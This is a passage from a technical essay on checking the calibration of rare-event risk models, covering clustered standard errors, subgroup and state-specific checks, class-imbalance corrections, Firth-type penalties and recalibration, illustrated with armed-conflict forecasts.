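| 20 years of 150 units | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 60 years of 50 units | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 20 years of 1,500 units | 0.08 | 0.24 |

Adding units has limited value, because even an infinite number would leave a standard error of 0.01/√20, or 0.22 percentage points. Switching from countries to small map cells multiplies the rows but adds no years.

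A shock like this is hard to see in the data. It would raise the standard deviation of the number of wars per year from 1.7 to 2.3, and a chi-squared test comparing the 20 yearly counts with their predictions would detect it only a little more than half the time.

In the running example, a yearly shock of this relative size would widen the 95% interval for the calibration intercept from [−0.49, 0.04] to roughly [−0.6, 0.1]. It would affect the calibration slope less. If a shock moves all logits in a year by the same amount, and each year has a similar mix of predictions, it changes the level of risk but not the contrast between safe and dangerous countries. A shock that mainly affects dangerous countries would make the slope less certain too.

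*Why Do Companies Fail?* (2016), a Reserve Bank of Australia study, uses a model with a separate intercept for each year. These intercepts absorb the business cycle and institutional changes such as new insolvency laws. This helps explain past failures, but a forecaster has to predict next year's failures without knowing next year's intercept.

### Resampling countries, years or both

The bootstrap estimates a standard error by drawing new datasets from the existing one, with replacement, and recalculating the result each time. To preserve dependence between rows, the analyst draws whole clusters. The analyst can resample by country, drawing 150 countries and keeping all the years of each, or by year, drawing 20 years and keeping all the countries in each.

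The table shows roughly what each method would give for the overall event rate in two versions of the panel of 150 countries over 20 years. One version has a yearly shock, as above. The other has no shocks, but half of the countries have a hazard of 0.2% and half have a hazard of 3.8%.

| Source of dependence | True standard error | Resampling rows | Resampling countries | Resampling years | Combined |
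| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly shock | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Lasting differences | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Resampling countries misses the shock completely, because every resampled dataset contains the same 20 years. The combined column adds the variances from resampling countries and years and subtracts the variance from resampling rows, which would otherwise count twice. It comes close in both cases, so it is the safer choice when an analyst suspects both kinds of dependence. (Several figures are slightly low because 20 years is a small number of clusters.)

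The choice also depends on what the analyst wants to generalise to. Resampling countries shows how the result might differ for other countries, and resampling years shows how it might differ in other years. For a model that will keep forecasting the same 150 countries, resampling years matters more. A bank that will apply its default model to new borrowers needs to resample both borrowers and years.

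None of this is enough if shocks last for several years, as recessions and regional wars do. One remedy is to resample blocks of consecutive years, the moving block bootstrap studied in *Inference in dynamic models for panel data using the moving block bootstrap* (2025). *Standard errors for two-way clustering with serially correlated time effects* (2022) uses formulas instead. Hounyo and Lin (2026), in *Bootstrap Inference under General Two-way Clustering*, allow for both persistent shocks and dependence between units, such as neighbouring countries. Their method is for linear regression, though, so it doesn't apply directly to a calibration slope from a logistic regression. With 20 years of data, blocks of five years leave the equivalent of four independent observations, and using a formula instead doesn't make up for having so few.

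### Calibrated overall, wrong in every region and decade

Pooling can also hide errors in the predictions themselves. Suppose a model gives each of 3,000 country-years a 2% chance of war, and the country-years are split equally among four groups, one for each combination of two regions and two decades. The expected number of wars is then 15 in each group.

| Observed wars | 1990s | 2000s | Total (30 expected) |
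| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | 27 | 13 | 40 |
| South | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total (30 expected) | 40 | 20 | 60 |

The model predicts the total of 60 exactly, but it is wrong by a third in both regions and both decades. A model with varied predictions can make the same errors and still have a pooled calibration curve that lies on the diagonal. This happens if the regions and decades are equally represented at each level of predicted hazard, because the errors then cancel in the average.

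Dawid proved a theorem that explains why such errors matter. As Lai and colleagues summarise it, a forecaster who uses all available information should expect to be calibrated in the long run on any set of cases chosen without knowledge of their outcomes. We know in advance which countries are in the North, so if the model's hazards for them are persistently too low, the model leaves out information that it could have used.

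Subgroup checks have few events, so it helps to compare subgroups directly. Neither region's total is clearly wrong by itself, since 40 and 20 wars are each only 1.8 standard errors from the expected 30. But the difference between them is 2.6 standard errors from zero. An analyst can test this difference by adding a region indicator to the recalibration model, with the predicted logit as an offset. A worldwide shock hits both regions, so it largely cancels out of this comparison, but it doesn't cancel out of a comparison between decades. With the yearly shock described above, the difference between the 1990s and the 2000s would be only about 2.0 standard errors from zero, and chance would be a more plausible explanation.

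### Calibration curves for clustered data

Separate tables become unwieldy when there are many regions or hospitals. *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling* (Barreñada, De Cock Campo and colleagues, 2025) proposes three ways to draw calibration curves that allow for differences between clusters, which are hospitals in its examples.

- Clustered group calibration (CG-C) sorts each hospital's patients into ten groups by predicted risk. For each group, a random-effects meta-analysis then combines the hospitals' average predictions and event rates.
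- Two-stage meta-analysis calibration (2MA-C) fits a smooth curve for each hospital, using either loess or splines (joined polynomial pieces). It then combines the curves by meta-analysis at 100 predicted risks from 1% to 99%.
- Mixed model calibration (MIX-C) fits one logistic regression to all patients, with an overall curve and a random deviation for each hospital. It pulls the curves of small hospitals towards the overall curve.

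Barreñada and colleagues compared the methods on simulated patients from 200 hospitals, where on average 30% had the event. The validation samples had 5 or 30 hospitals with about 20 or 200 events each. MIX-C came closest to the true curve for an average hospital in every scenario, and 2MA-C with splines also did well in large samples. An ordinary curve that ignored the hospitals was considerably worse, especially when hospitals differed a lot. In an earlier version of their paper, the typical error in one scenario with large validation samples and strong clustering was about 2 percentage points for MIX-C and for 2MA-C with splines, 4 for the ordinary curve and 26 for 2MA-C with loess.

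This comparison is somewhat unfair to the ordinary curve, which estimates the average risk over all patients rather than the risk in an average hospital. For rare events, the two can differ considerably. Suppose the standard deviation between hospitals is 0.9 on the logit scale, about the amount in the strong-clustering scenarios. If the risk in an average hospital is 1%, the average risk over all hospitals is about 1.5%, because high-risk hospitals raise the average by more than low-risk ones lower it. Predicting the total number of events requires the ordinary curve, with standard errors that allow for clustering.

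Barreñada and colleagues tested calibration curves for individual hospitals on synthetic patients modelled on ten real hospitals. MIX-C was generally the most accurate method with fewer than 500 events per hospital, because it also uses information from the other hospitals. With more events, loess was more accurate if the true risks came from a random forest.

A clustered curve can have two kinds of interval. A confidence interval shows how uncertain the average curve is, and a prediction interval shows where the curve of a new cluster might lie. With J clusters, 2MA-C calculates the prediction interval on the logit scale as

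average ± t·√(τ² + SE²),

where τ is the standard deviation between clusters, SE the standard error of the average, and t a value from the t-distribution with J − 2 degrees of freedom. Suppose that among patients with a predicted risk of 2%, the estimated risk in an average hospital is also 2%, with τ = 0.5, SE = 0.15 and 14 hospitals. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5% to 2.7%, but the prediction interval is 0.7% to 6.0%. More hospitals would narrow the confidence interval towards zero width, while the prediction interval would stay wide because hospitals really do differ. Barreñada and colleagues therefore advise against calling a model "well calibrated" on the basis of the average curve alone.

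They recommend 2MA-C with splines for the average curve and its prediction interval, and MIX-C for individual clusters. No method's prediction intervals were reliable in every scenario. The intervals were generally too narrow, especially in small samples and at predicted risks far from the overall event rate.

Rare transitions would cause problems for all three methods. A group without events has no logit, so CG-C would need an arbitrary correction for most groups. The default grid for 2MA-C starts at 1%, which would leave out six of the ten groups in the running example, so a grid spaced evenly in logits would be better. The 60 wars in five regions average 12 per region, fewer than in the smallest simulated samples, so the data can probably support nothing more complex than a model with a random intercept for each region.

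### Peace and conflict in one check

Some forecasts predict whether a country will be at war next year, whether or not it is at war now, and so combine onset with continuation. Suppose the validation data contain 2,500 country-years that begin in peace and 500 that begin in war. War starts in 2% of the first group and continues in 85% of the second. A model that uses only the current state predicts 2% for every country-year in the first group and 85% for every one in the second.

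This model scores well on every pooled measure, but it can't identify which peaceful country is in danger or which war is about to end. Its pooled calibration intercept is 0, its slope is 1 and its AUC is 0.93. War occurs in 475 of the 3,000 rows, or 15.8%, so the uncertainty term of the Brier score is 0.1333. The model's Brier score is (2,500 × 0.0196 + 500 × 0.1275)/3,000 = 0.0376, which gives a skill score of 72%. Within each state, peace or war, its skill score is zero and its AUC is 0.5.

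A model can rank peaceful countries in the wrong order without much effect on the pooled results. Suppose it predicts 0.8% for half of the peace years and 3.2% for the other half, when the true rates are 3.2% and 0.8% respectively. It still predicts 85% for every conflict year.

| Measure | Current state only, all rows | Reversed onset risks, all rows | Reversed onset risks, peace years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
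| Calibration intercept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.95 | −1 |
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Brier skill score | 72% | 72% | −2% |

The pooled slope has a 95% interval of about 0.89 to 1.02, which includes 1, so a test would not reject the model. The slope depends almost entirely on the large gap between peace and conflict years, which any model that includes the current state captures. On a plot with axes from 0 to 100%, the reversal at the bottom would be too small to notice.

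*Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) illustrates this problem in meteorology with two imaginary islands where the weather is unpredictable, so forecasters can only draw at random from each island's usual range of temperatures. The pooled Brier skill score for predicting temperatures above zero should be zero. Instead it rises as the islands' climates move apart, because the score's baseline is a single average for both islands. Real forecasts show a similar effect. For winter days with more than 5 mm of precipitation in the United States, a common score for yes-or-no forecasts was about 0.42 when calculated from all locations pooled together, but 0.28 when averaged over six groups of locations with similar base rates.

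One remedy is to give the baseline a separate base rate for each state. Its Brier score then becomes 0.0376, and the model that uses only the current state correctly gets a skill score of zero. But the skill score still gives more weight to rows with more uncertain outcomes, as Hamill and Juras warn. Conflict years make up a sixth of the rows but 57% of the baseline score, so a small improvement in predicting the end of wars could hide poor predictions of their onset.

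Briggs and Ruppert, in *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations*, also compare forecasts with a baseline that uses the previous state. They prefer one combined score for formal tests because separate scores for each previous state require two tests, but a combined score can hide differences between the states. In their data, one of two sources of rain forecasts for Oklahoma City had the better overall skill (0.25 against 0.21). It was far better after wet days (0.33 against 0.11) but slightly worse after dry ones (0.23 against 0.25), so the overall score ranks the two sources in the wrong order for someone who mainly wants to know when a dry spell will end.

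Entry and exit therefore need separate checks, each with its own decile plot, intercept, slope and baseline. In the example above, the entry check would use the 2,500 peace years and their 50 onsets. The exit check would use the 500 conflict years, including the 75 in which the war ended, and its hazard would be 1 minus the predicted probability that the war continues.

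## What poor calibration says about the model, and when to recalibrate

A failed calibration check shows that predicted and observed rates differ, but it doesn't identify the cause. In the running example, the model predicts 73.8 wars where 60 occurred, and its calibration slope is 0.64. Each result has several possible causes, which need different remedies. To tell them apart, an analyst has to work out what else each cause would change in the data and check for those changes.

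### A wrong level

If the slope is near 1 but the calibration intercept is clearly not 0, only the overall level of the predicted hazards is wrong. The usual causes are a changed base rate, a changed definition of the event, and fitting the model to data in which events were deliberately oversampled.

A model can stay calibrated when the base rate changes. If wars become more common because more countries are in recession, and the model includes recessions, its predictions rise too and the intercept stays at 0. The intercept moves when the hazard changes for countries with the same predictor values, for instance because foreign powers have stopped arming rebels. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) describes a simple version, prior probability shift, in which the event becomes more or less common but the predictors keep the same distribution among cases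 with the event and among cases without it. All the predicted odds are then wrong by the same factor, and a new intercept fully corrects the model. An analyst can test for this by comparing the predictors of event rows in the old and new data, then those of non-event rows.

A changed definition can produce the same intercept. Suppose a conflict counts as a war in the fitting data once it has killed 1,000 people in a year, but in the validation data once it has killed 25. The model will seem to predict too few wars. The errors should start in the year the coding changed, and the extra wars should be small ones. Applying both definitions to the same years shows whether the change caused the errors. Better detection has a similar effect. *Against reflexive recalibration* describes a prostate cancer model that underestimated risk, possibly because doctors had moved from taking six tissue samples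 per biopsy to taking twelve.

Sometimes poor calibration has two possible causes. Another model in the collection overestimated the seven-year risk of cardiometabolic disease in AusDiab, an Australian study. It had been fitted to data from 1989 to 2005, before the use of statins and blood pressure drugs grew, and cardiovascular disease was defined differently in those data. Either difference could explain the overestimate, and the calibration intercept can't show how much each contributed.

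### Samples that leave out most non-events

A wrong level is easiest to correct when sampling caused it, because the analyst can calculate the size of the error in advance. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, discuss a dataset with 303,814 rows, each representing a pair of countries in one year, of which 1,042 were at war. They recommend collecting all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful rows, which can save up to 99% of the variable costs of data collection.

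Suppose a sample keeps a share s₁ of the events and a share s₀ of the non-events, chosen at random within each group. For any combination of predictor values, the expected number of events shrinks by the factor s₁ and the number of non-events by s₀, so

odds in the sample = (s₁/s₀) × odds in the population.

In logits, this adds the constant ln(s₁/s₀) to every row. A logistic regression on the sample therefore estimates the right coefficients for the predictors, but its intercept is too high by ln(s₁/s₀). The overall odds follow the same rule. If τ is the base rate in the population and ȳ the share of events in the sample, then

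s₁/s₀ = [(1 − τ)/τ] · [ȳ/(1 − ȳ)],

and the corrected intercept is the estimated one minus the logarithm of this quantity. This is King and Zeng's prior correction. With a true rate of 2% and a half-and-half sample, the analyst subtracts ln 49 = 3.89. A prediction of 50% becomes 2%, and a prediction of 80% becomes 7.5%.

Instead of correcting the intercept, the analyst can weight the rows during fitting, here by 0.04 for events and 1.96 for non-events. King and Zeng consider weighting more robust when the model has the wrong form, but weighting makes the usual standard errors badly wrong. Wang (2020) proves in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* that, when the model is correct, fitting unweighted rows and correcting the intercept gives estimates at least as precise as those from weighting.

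Dropping non-events makes the estimates somewhat less precise. For weak effects, keeping m non-events per event multiplies the standard errors by roughly √(1 + 1/m), so they grow by about 40% with one non-event per event and 10% with five. The validation data must keep the original base rate, or carry weights that restore it, or the observed rates will be wrong too.

### What balancing the classes does to probabilities

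Many machine-learning practitioners balance their fitting data for a different reason. At a base rate of 2%, a classifier that never predicts war is right 98% of the time. They therefore remove non-events, duplicate events or create artificial ones until both outcomes are equally common, and few then correct the predicted probabilities. The best-known way to create artificial events is SMOTE, which places new points between real events with similar predictors.

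Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, simulated the effects of these corrections on logistic regression. When 1% of cases had the event, all three methods gave median calibration intercepts of −4.5 or lower, close to the −ln 99, or −4.6, implied by the prior correction formula. The predicted odds were about a hundred times too high, and the models ranked cases no better than models fitted to the original data. Balancing let the models detect more events at a threshold of 50%, but lowering the original model's threshold had much the same effect.

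Real data give the same result. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without balancing on ten clinical datasets. In a study of coronary disease with 11.1% events, duplicating events moved the intercept of a logistic model from 0.05 to −2.08, which equals −ln(0.889/0.111). The AUC stayed at 0.76, while the Brier score rose from 0.089 to 0.201.

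Prior correction does not reliably fix predictions from a model trained with SMOTE, because the artificial events change what events look like as well as how common they are. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reaches this conclusion for tree-based models, and one of Andersen and colleagues' datasets illustrates it. In that dataset, 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes, and the formula implies an intercept of −3.18. A boosted-tree model had an intercept of −3.27 when events were duplicated, but −1.81 with SMOTE. Subtracting 3.18 from the SMOTE model's log-odds would therefore make the predicted odds about a quarter of what they should be.

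Recalibrating on data with the original base rate may not always solve the problem. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* reports that it eliminated the damage, but Andersen and colleagues cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which standard recalibration did not fully eliminate it. Fitting the model to the original data avoids the need for this correction.

A calibration check can also miss inflated predictions when researchers resample the whole dataset before splitting it. The validation rows then have an artificial base rate too, so predictions that are far too high for the real population can appear calibrated. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 37% of applications resample before splitting.

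### A slope below 1

Overfitting is the usual cause of a slope below 1. But the predictors' effects may also have weakened since the fitting period, or the predictors may be measured less accurately in the new data.

We can estimate how much overfitting would produce a given slope. By the earlier approximation, chance errors in K coefficients estimated from E events add about K/E to the variance of the predicted logits. That variance is 2.13 in the running example. If overfitting alone caused the slope of 0.64, 36% of the variance, or 0.77, would be spurious, and the model would need about 77 coefficients for every 100 wars in its fitting data. A model with ten coefficients and 100 wars should have a slope of about 0.95, so most of the shortfall would have to come from something else, or from chance, since the interval for the slope runs from 0.46 to 0.82.

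Cross-validation on the fitting data is a more direct test. It repeatedly fits the model to most of the rows and checks it on the rest, which come from the same population and period. As van den Goorbergh and colleagues note, a slope below 1 here reflects only overfitting. If the slope is 0.95 in cross-validation and 0.64 in later years, the world or the measurements have probably changed. For panel data, the analyst should hold out whole countries or years. Otherwise the held-out rows share shocks with the fitting rows, and overfitting may not show.

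To find out which effects weakened, the analyst can add the predictors to a regression on the new data, with the predicted logit as an offset. Each coefficient then estimates how much that predictor's effect has changed. Overfitting causes small errors in many coefficients, whereas a real change may affect just one. Two dementia models in *Against reflexive recalibration* underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones, even after other researchers refitted the intercept. The models had been fitted to data from younger people, and the links between dementia and predictors such as cholesterol vary with age.

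Less accurate measurement of a predictor is harder to distinguish from a weaker effect, because noise in the predictor also flattens its relationship with the outcome. Comparing both measurements for the same units would separate the two explanations. Without such data, an unusually large variance of the predictor in the new data is at least a warning sign of noisier measurement.

### Errors that change with time at risk

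Calibration can also vary with how long a unit has been at risk. Suppose countries are most likely to return to war soon after a peace agreement, and the hazard falls year by year. A model without elapsed time averages over this decline, so it predicts too few wars in early years and too many in later ones, even though the pooled intercept can still be 0. Comparing observed and expected events by time at risk, or adding elapsed time to the recalibration model, can reveal these errors.

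If every country entered observation in the same year, this pattern is indistinguishable from a worldwide decline in war. If countries entered in different years, a regression can include both elapsed time and calendar year.

Unobserved differences between units produce the same falling event rate even though no unit's hazard falls, as in the two-type example. With one spell per unit and no further information, the event rates by year aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

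Repeated events can help distinguish a hazard that falls with time for every unit from one that falls only because high-risk units leave the risk set first. Suppose that half the units have an annual hazard of 10% and half have one of 2%, and that they return to the risk set after an event with their hazards unchanged. Units whose first event came in year 1 are mostly high-risk, and they start their second spell with an average hazard of 8.7%. For units whose first event came in year 20, the average is 6.0%. If instead all units had the same hazard and it fell with time in each spell, both groups would start their second spell with the same hazard. This test assumes that the event does not change the hazard by different amounts in the two groups.

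The effects of the observed predictors offer another clue. If a predictor doubles the hazard of both types, to 20% and 4%, the average hazard in year 1 is 12% with the predictor and 6% without it, a ratio of 2. By year 10 the averages are 6.6% and 4.5%, a ratio of 1.45, because high-risk units have left faster among those with the predictor. Unobserved differences therefore tend to lower the calibration slope in later periods, while a hazard that falls by the same proportion for everyone leaves the ratio at 2. A predictor whose real effect fades would produce a similar pattern, so this evidence is weaker than a comparison of repeated spells.

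Adding elapsed time to the model corrects the average hazards under either explanation, so which one is right may not matter for estimating the expected number of wars next year. It matters a lot for estimating a particular country's ten-year risk, as in the two-type example.

### A curved plot

A calibration plot that bends usually means a predictor has the wrong functional form. Suppose each doubling of national income lowers the logit of war by the same amount, but the model assumes each extra $1,000 does. The true relationship is steep among poor countries and flatter among rich ones, but the model fits a straight line through it. It therefore predicts too few wars at both ends and too many in the middle, the same pattern as the earlier example with 13, 6 and 53 wars.

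To find which predictor is responsible for poor calibration, the analyst can group the rows by each predictor in turn and compare observed with expected events. A plot by predicted hazard does not show this because it combines all the predictors. Grouping by income, for example, would clearly show a bend in the effect of income. Finding a missing interaction requires grouping by two predictors at once, and few rare-event datasets have enough events for that.

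The wrong link function can also bend the plot, but only slightly at low hazards. Between hazards of 1% and 14%, the difference between the logit and complementary log-log scales changes by only 0.07, an error of about 7% in the odds. So if a middle group in a plot of war onset has a third of its expected events, the link is not the reason. For exits from war, with hazards of 15% to 50%, the link could be the reason, and refitting with the other one takes little time.

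### Do logistic models underestimate rare events?

King and Zeng warn that logistic regression can "sharply underestimate" the probability of rare events. If so, a positive calibration intercept might be a side effect of rarity. Some readers took this warning as a reason to distrust any model of a rare event. In *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, Allison (2012) replies that the number of events matters, not their share of the rows. Allison considers 20 events in 1,000 rows a problem but 2,000 events in 100,000 rows no problem, although the base rate is 2% in both.

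King and Zeng give a rough formula for the bias of the estimated intercept in a simple model with base rate π and n rows:

bias ≈ (π − 0.5) / (nπ(1 − π)).

With 60 events in 3,000 rows, the formula gives a bias of −0.008 in the log-odds, which makes the odds about 0.8% too low. With 6 events in 300 rows, the bias is −0.08. With 20 events, it is about −0.025 whether the data have 1,000 rows or 100,000. For rare events, the bias is almost exactly −1 divided by twice the number of events, which supports Allison.

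So do King and Zeng's own simulations. They generated data with one predictor and compared ordinary logistic regression with their corrected method. The last column below shows the average difference between the two methods' relative risk estimates. The number of events is the product of the first two columns.

| Rows | Share with event | Events | Difference in relative risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
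| 500 | 1.1% | 5.5 | 332% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 11 | 173% |
| 500 | 2.8% | 14 | 128% |
| 2,000 | 1.1% | 22 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | 28 | 63% |
| 20,000 | 0.15% | 30 | 53.5% |
| 2,000 | 2.8% | 56 | 28% |

Doubling the number of events roughly halves the difference. King and Zeng's case with 20,000 rows has only 30 events, and its result is close to that for 1,000 rows with 28 events, though they use it to argue that no sample is large enough if events are sufficiently rare. Wang proves that the variance of the estimates also shrinks with the number of events rather than the number of rows. The papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Allison says King and Zeng described the problem accurately, and King and Zeng treat sample size and rarity as interchangeable measures of information.

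A logistic model can underestimate the logit on average even though its predicted probabilities add up to exactly the observed number of events in the fitting data. Suppose a model has only an intercept, the true rate is 6 events in 300 rows, and chance produces either 3 or 9 events with equal probability. The average predicted rate is exactly 2%, the true rate. But the logits are −4.60 and −3.48, which average −4.04, while the true logit is −3.89. The average is too low because a shortfall of three events lowers the logit by more than a surplus of three raises it.

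King and Zeng explain that when the model has predictors, errors in the other coefficients tend to offset the error in the intercept, so the predicted total still matches the observed total. Because those coefficients are too large, the main sign on new data is a slope below 1, not a positive calibration intercept. In any case, with 60 events, a bias of 0.008 in the intercept is far smaller than its standard error of 0.13.

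### Firth's penalty, FLIC and FLAC

To reduce small-sample bias, Allison recommends a method by the statistician David Firth, suggests that analysts could always use it, and invites counter-arguments. One counter-argument, from *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2017), is that the method improves the coefficients but makes the predicted probabilities too high on average.

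Firth's method adds a term for each row to the equations Σx(y − ĥ) = 0 that ordinary logistic regression solves:

Σx[y − ĥ + w(½ − ĥ)] = 0.

The weight w is the row's leverage, a measure of its influence on the fit. The extra term has the same effect as adding two artificial rows with the same predictors, one with the event and one without, each with weight w/2. The artificial rows keep coefficients finite when a predictor perfectly separates events from non-events, but they also pull the predictions towards 50% because half of them are events.

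The leverages add up to the number of coefficients, including the intercept, so a model with ten predictors gains 11 artificial rows, 5.5 of them events. With 60 events in 3,000 rows, the event rate rises from 2% to 65.5/3,011, or 2.18%, which is about 9% too high. Puhr and colleagues simulated this situation with fairly weak effects and found an average overprediction of 8.6%.

One of the two proposed corrections, FLIC (Firth's logistic regression with intercept correction), keeps Firth's coefficients for the predictors and re-estimates the intercept by ordinary maximum likelihood, with the rest of the model as an offset. The predicted number of events then equals the observed number again.

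FLAC, for "added covariate", takes more steps:

1. Fit the model with Firth's method and calculate each row's leverage.
2. Build the enlarged dataset of real and artificial rows.
3. Add an indicator that is 0 for real rows and 1 for artificial ones.
4. Fit an ordinary logistic regression to the enlarged data, and set the indicator to 0 when predicting.

The indicator absorbs the higher event rate of the artificial rows, so they still stabilise the coefficients but no longer raise the predictions.

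Puhr and colleagues illustrate both with a small table. In it, 5 of 100 people without a risk factor have the event, and 1 of 5 people with it does. Ordinary logistic regression predicts risks of 5% and 20% for the two groups. Firth's method predicts 5.4% and 25%, so its average prediction is 11.6% too high relative to the observed rate. FLIC gives 4.9% and 22.8%, and FLAC gives 5.2% and 16.8%. The FLIC and FLAC predictions each add up to the observed total of 6 events.

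The next table shows their simulation results for 3,000 rows, 2% events and ten predictors. The average prediction and the typical error (root mean squared error of individual probabilities) come from the simulations with weak effects. Ridge regression, included for comparison, shrinks coefficients by penalising their squares.

| Method | Average prediction | Slope, weak effects | Slope, strong effects | Typical error (points) |
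| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary logistic | exact | 0.71 | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| Firth | 8.6% too high | 0.66 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| FLIC | exact | 0.71 | 0.94 | 1.09 |
| FLAC | exact | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| King and Zeng | 17.1% too high | 0.62 | 0.87 | 1.28 |
| Ridge | exact | 1.22 | 1.02 | 0.93 |

King and Zeng's preferred method raises the predictions further, to allow for uncertainty in the coefficients. When a logit is uncertain and the hazard is low, the average of the possible hazards is higher than the hazard at the average logit. This adds bias, but they argue that it reduces the typical error. In Puhr and colleagues' simulations, their method had the largest typical error in almost every setting, though Puhr and colleagues caution that the ranking of methods depends on the setting. Ridge regression had the smallest typical error, but when effects were weak its calibration slope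 varied widely between datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.53.

For predicted hazards, FLAC is a sensible default when events are few, and Puhr and colleagues slightly prefer it to FLIC. Neither method prevents overfitting. With ten weak predictors and 60 events, the calibration slope with FLAC was still only 0.76.

### Three ways to recalibrate

If the predicted probabilities are wrong but the data are sound, the analyst can adjust the predictions without refitting the model. Intercept-only recalibration adds a constant to every predicted logit. Intercept-and-slope recalibration also multiplies the logits by a constant. Machine-learning researchers call a version of this Platt scaling. Flexible recalibration replaces this linear adjustment with a smooth or isotonic curve.

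For the running example, the three methods give these results. Isotonic regression here just returns each group's observed rate.

| Recalibration | Expected wars, eight safest groups | Expected wars, top group | Log-likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.6 | 42 | −275.5 |
| Intercept only | 14.9 | 34 | −274.0 |
| Intercept and slope | 26 | 23 | −267.1 |
| Isotonic | 26 | 22 | −266.8 |
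| Observed | 26 | 22 | |

Adding the slope fixes nearly all the errors that remain after changing only the intercept. The isotonic curve improves the log-likelihood by only 0.3 more, despite estimating ten rates instead of two parameters, so there is no evidence of a bend in the calibration curve worth correcting. All these figures come from the rows used for recalibration, so the adjusted model needs to be checked on other rows.

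Every estimated correction adds noise. Suppose the true error in the level is a, and its estimate has standard error s. The squared error on the logit scale is a² if the model is left alone and s² on average if it is corrected. Recalibration therefore reduces the expected error only if the true error is larger than the standard error of its estimate. With 60 events, s is 0.13, so an overall error of less than about 13% is not worth correcting from these data alone. With only 22 *Pseudomonas* infections, as in Heyard and colleagues' validation data, multiplying the logits by the estimated slope could easily have made the predictions worse.

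Recalibrating a model on the data used to fit it cannot correct overfitting, because the calibration slope on those data is 1 by construction. Recalibration can correct a model fitted to a balanced sample, if the analyst uses the original, unbalanced rows. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues did this by adjusting only the intercept, which brought the median calibration intercepts back to between −0.07 and 0.03 but left the slopes unchanged. After SMOTE, the slopes were often below 1.

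If a predictor's effect has changed, the model needs a new coefficient for that predictor, so none of the three methods can fully repair the model. Van Calster and colleagues recommend considering an update whenever calibration is poor, but note that re-estimating the whole model requires enough data.

### The case against recalibrating first

Recalibration removes miscalibration on the validation data whatever the cause, which is a problem when the cause lies outside the model. If the validation data mistakenly count small conflicts as wars, recalibration fits the predictions to the inflated war rate. The new calibration plot will look excellent, but the predictions will be too high under the original definition of war.

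A change in how people record a predictor can be just as misleading. *Against reflexive recalibration* suggests that the prostate cancer model may err because its fitting data recorded family history for everyone, whereas clinical records may mention it mainly when a relative had aggressive disease. A recorded family history would then indicate a higher risk in the clinical records than in the fitting data. Raising every prediction would correct the total but leave predictions too low for men with a recorded family history and too high for the others.

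Successful prevention can also make a model seem to overpredict. Suppose a government sends peacekeepers to countries with high predicted hazards, and they prevent half of the expected wars. If the analyst then halves the hazards for those countries, the government may conclude that they no longer need peacekeepers, although the lower hazards depend on the peacekeepers being there. The analyst needs to either add a variable for peacekeeping or state that the model predicts risk without it.

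Frequent recalibration can make predictions worse by adjusting them to temporary shocks. In the earlier panel of 150 countries, the hazard is 1% in some years and 3% in others, at random. Always predicting 2% gives a typical error of 1 percentage point in the year's average hazard. Resetting the level each January to the previous year's event rate gives a typical error of 1.8 points, because last year's shock is over and last year's event rate was a noisy estimate of that year's hazard. If shocks lasted for several years, updating could help, so the analyst needs to know how long they last.

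Waiting for a full explanation can also do harm, since people may be acting on hazards known to be twice as high as they should be. It is reasonable to adjust the intercept provisionally, provided the analyst keeps the original predictions and continues to look for the cause. If the cause is a sample with too few non-events, the analyst can correct the intercept immediately, because prior correction requires only the true base rate and the share of events in the sample.

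## Forecasts of armed conflict checked against later events

Forecasts of armed conflict are a good test case for calibration checks because researchers have published them years before the outcomes were known, so nobody could have tuned them to those outcomes. They also raise most of the problems described so far, including few events, shared shocks and a mixture of new and continuing wars.

### Simulating conflict to 2050

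Hegre, Karlsen and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050*, forecast internal conflict worldwide. They place each country in one of three states each year, which are no conflict, minor conflict and major conflict (at least 1,000 deaths in a year). A multinomial logit model, fitted to data from 1970 to 2009, gives the probability of moving between states from one year to the next. Its predictors include population, infant mortality, education, oil, ethnic divisions and conflict in neighbouring countries.

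Forecasting decades ahead requires future values of these predictors. PRIO's *Conflict Prediction*, a project page of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, describes a simulation that supplies them:

1. Calculate each country's probabilities of conflict for the first year.
2. Use these probabilities to draw at random which countries have a conflict.
3. Update the predictors. Population and education follow outside projections, while conflict history and neighbours' conflicts follow from the draw.
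4. Repeat for every year to 2050, then run the whole simulation many more times.

The forecast for a country in a given year is the share of simulations in which it has a conflict that year. This share is not a hazard, because it includes conflicts that began earlier. Suppose there are only two states, with an entry hazard of 2% and an exit hazard of 15% every year. The probability P of being at war then follows

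Pₜ = 0.85·Pₜ₋₁ + 0.02·(1 − Pₜ₋₁).

For a country that starts at peace, the probability of war rises from 2% in year one to 9.6% in year nine. For a country that starts at war, it falls from 85% to 28% over the same period, dropping below 50% in year five. Counting only probabilities above 50% as predictions of war would therefore miss many long wars, even if the probabilities were exactly correct.

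### The first nine years

Before publishing their forecasts, Hegre and colleagues fitted the model to data from 1970 to 2000 and tested it on 2007–2009, where its AUC was 0.937. *Can We Predict Civil War?* (Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk, 2021) later compared the published forecasts with events from 2010 to 2018. In both tests, a conflict counts as predicted if its forecast probability was above a threshold.

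| Years tested | Threshold | Conflicts caught | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2007–2009 | 30% | 79% | 8.5% |
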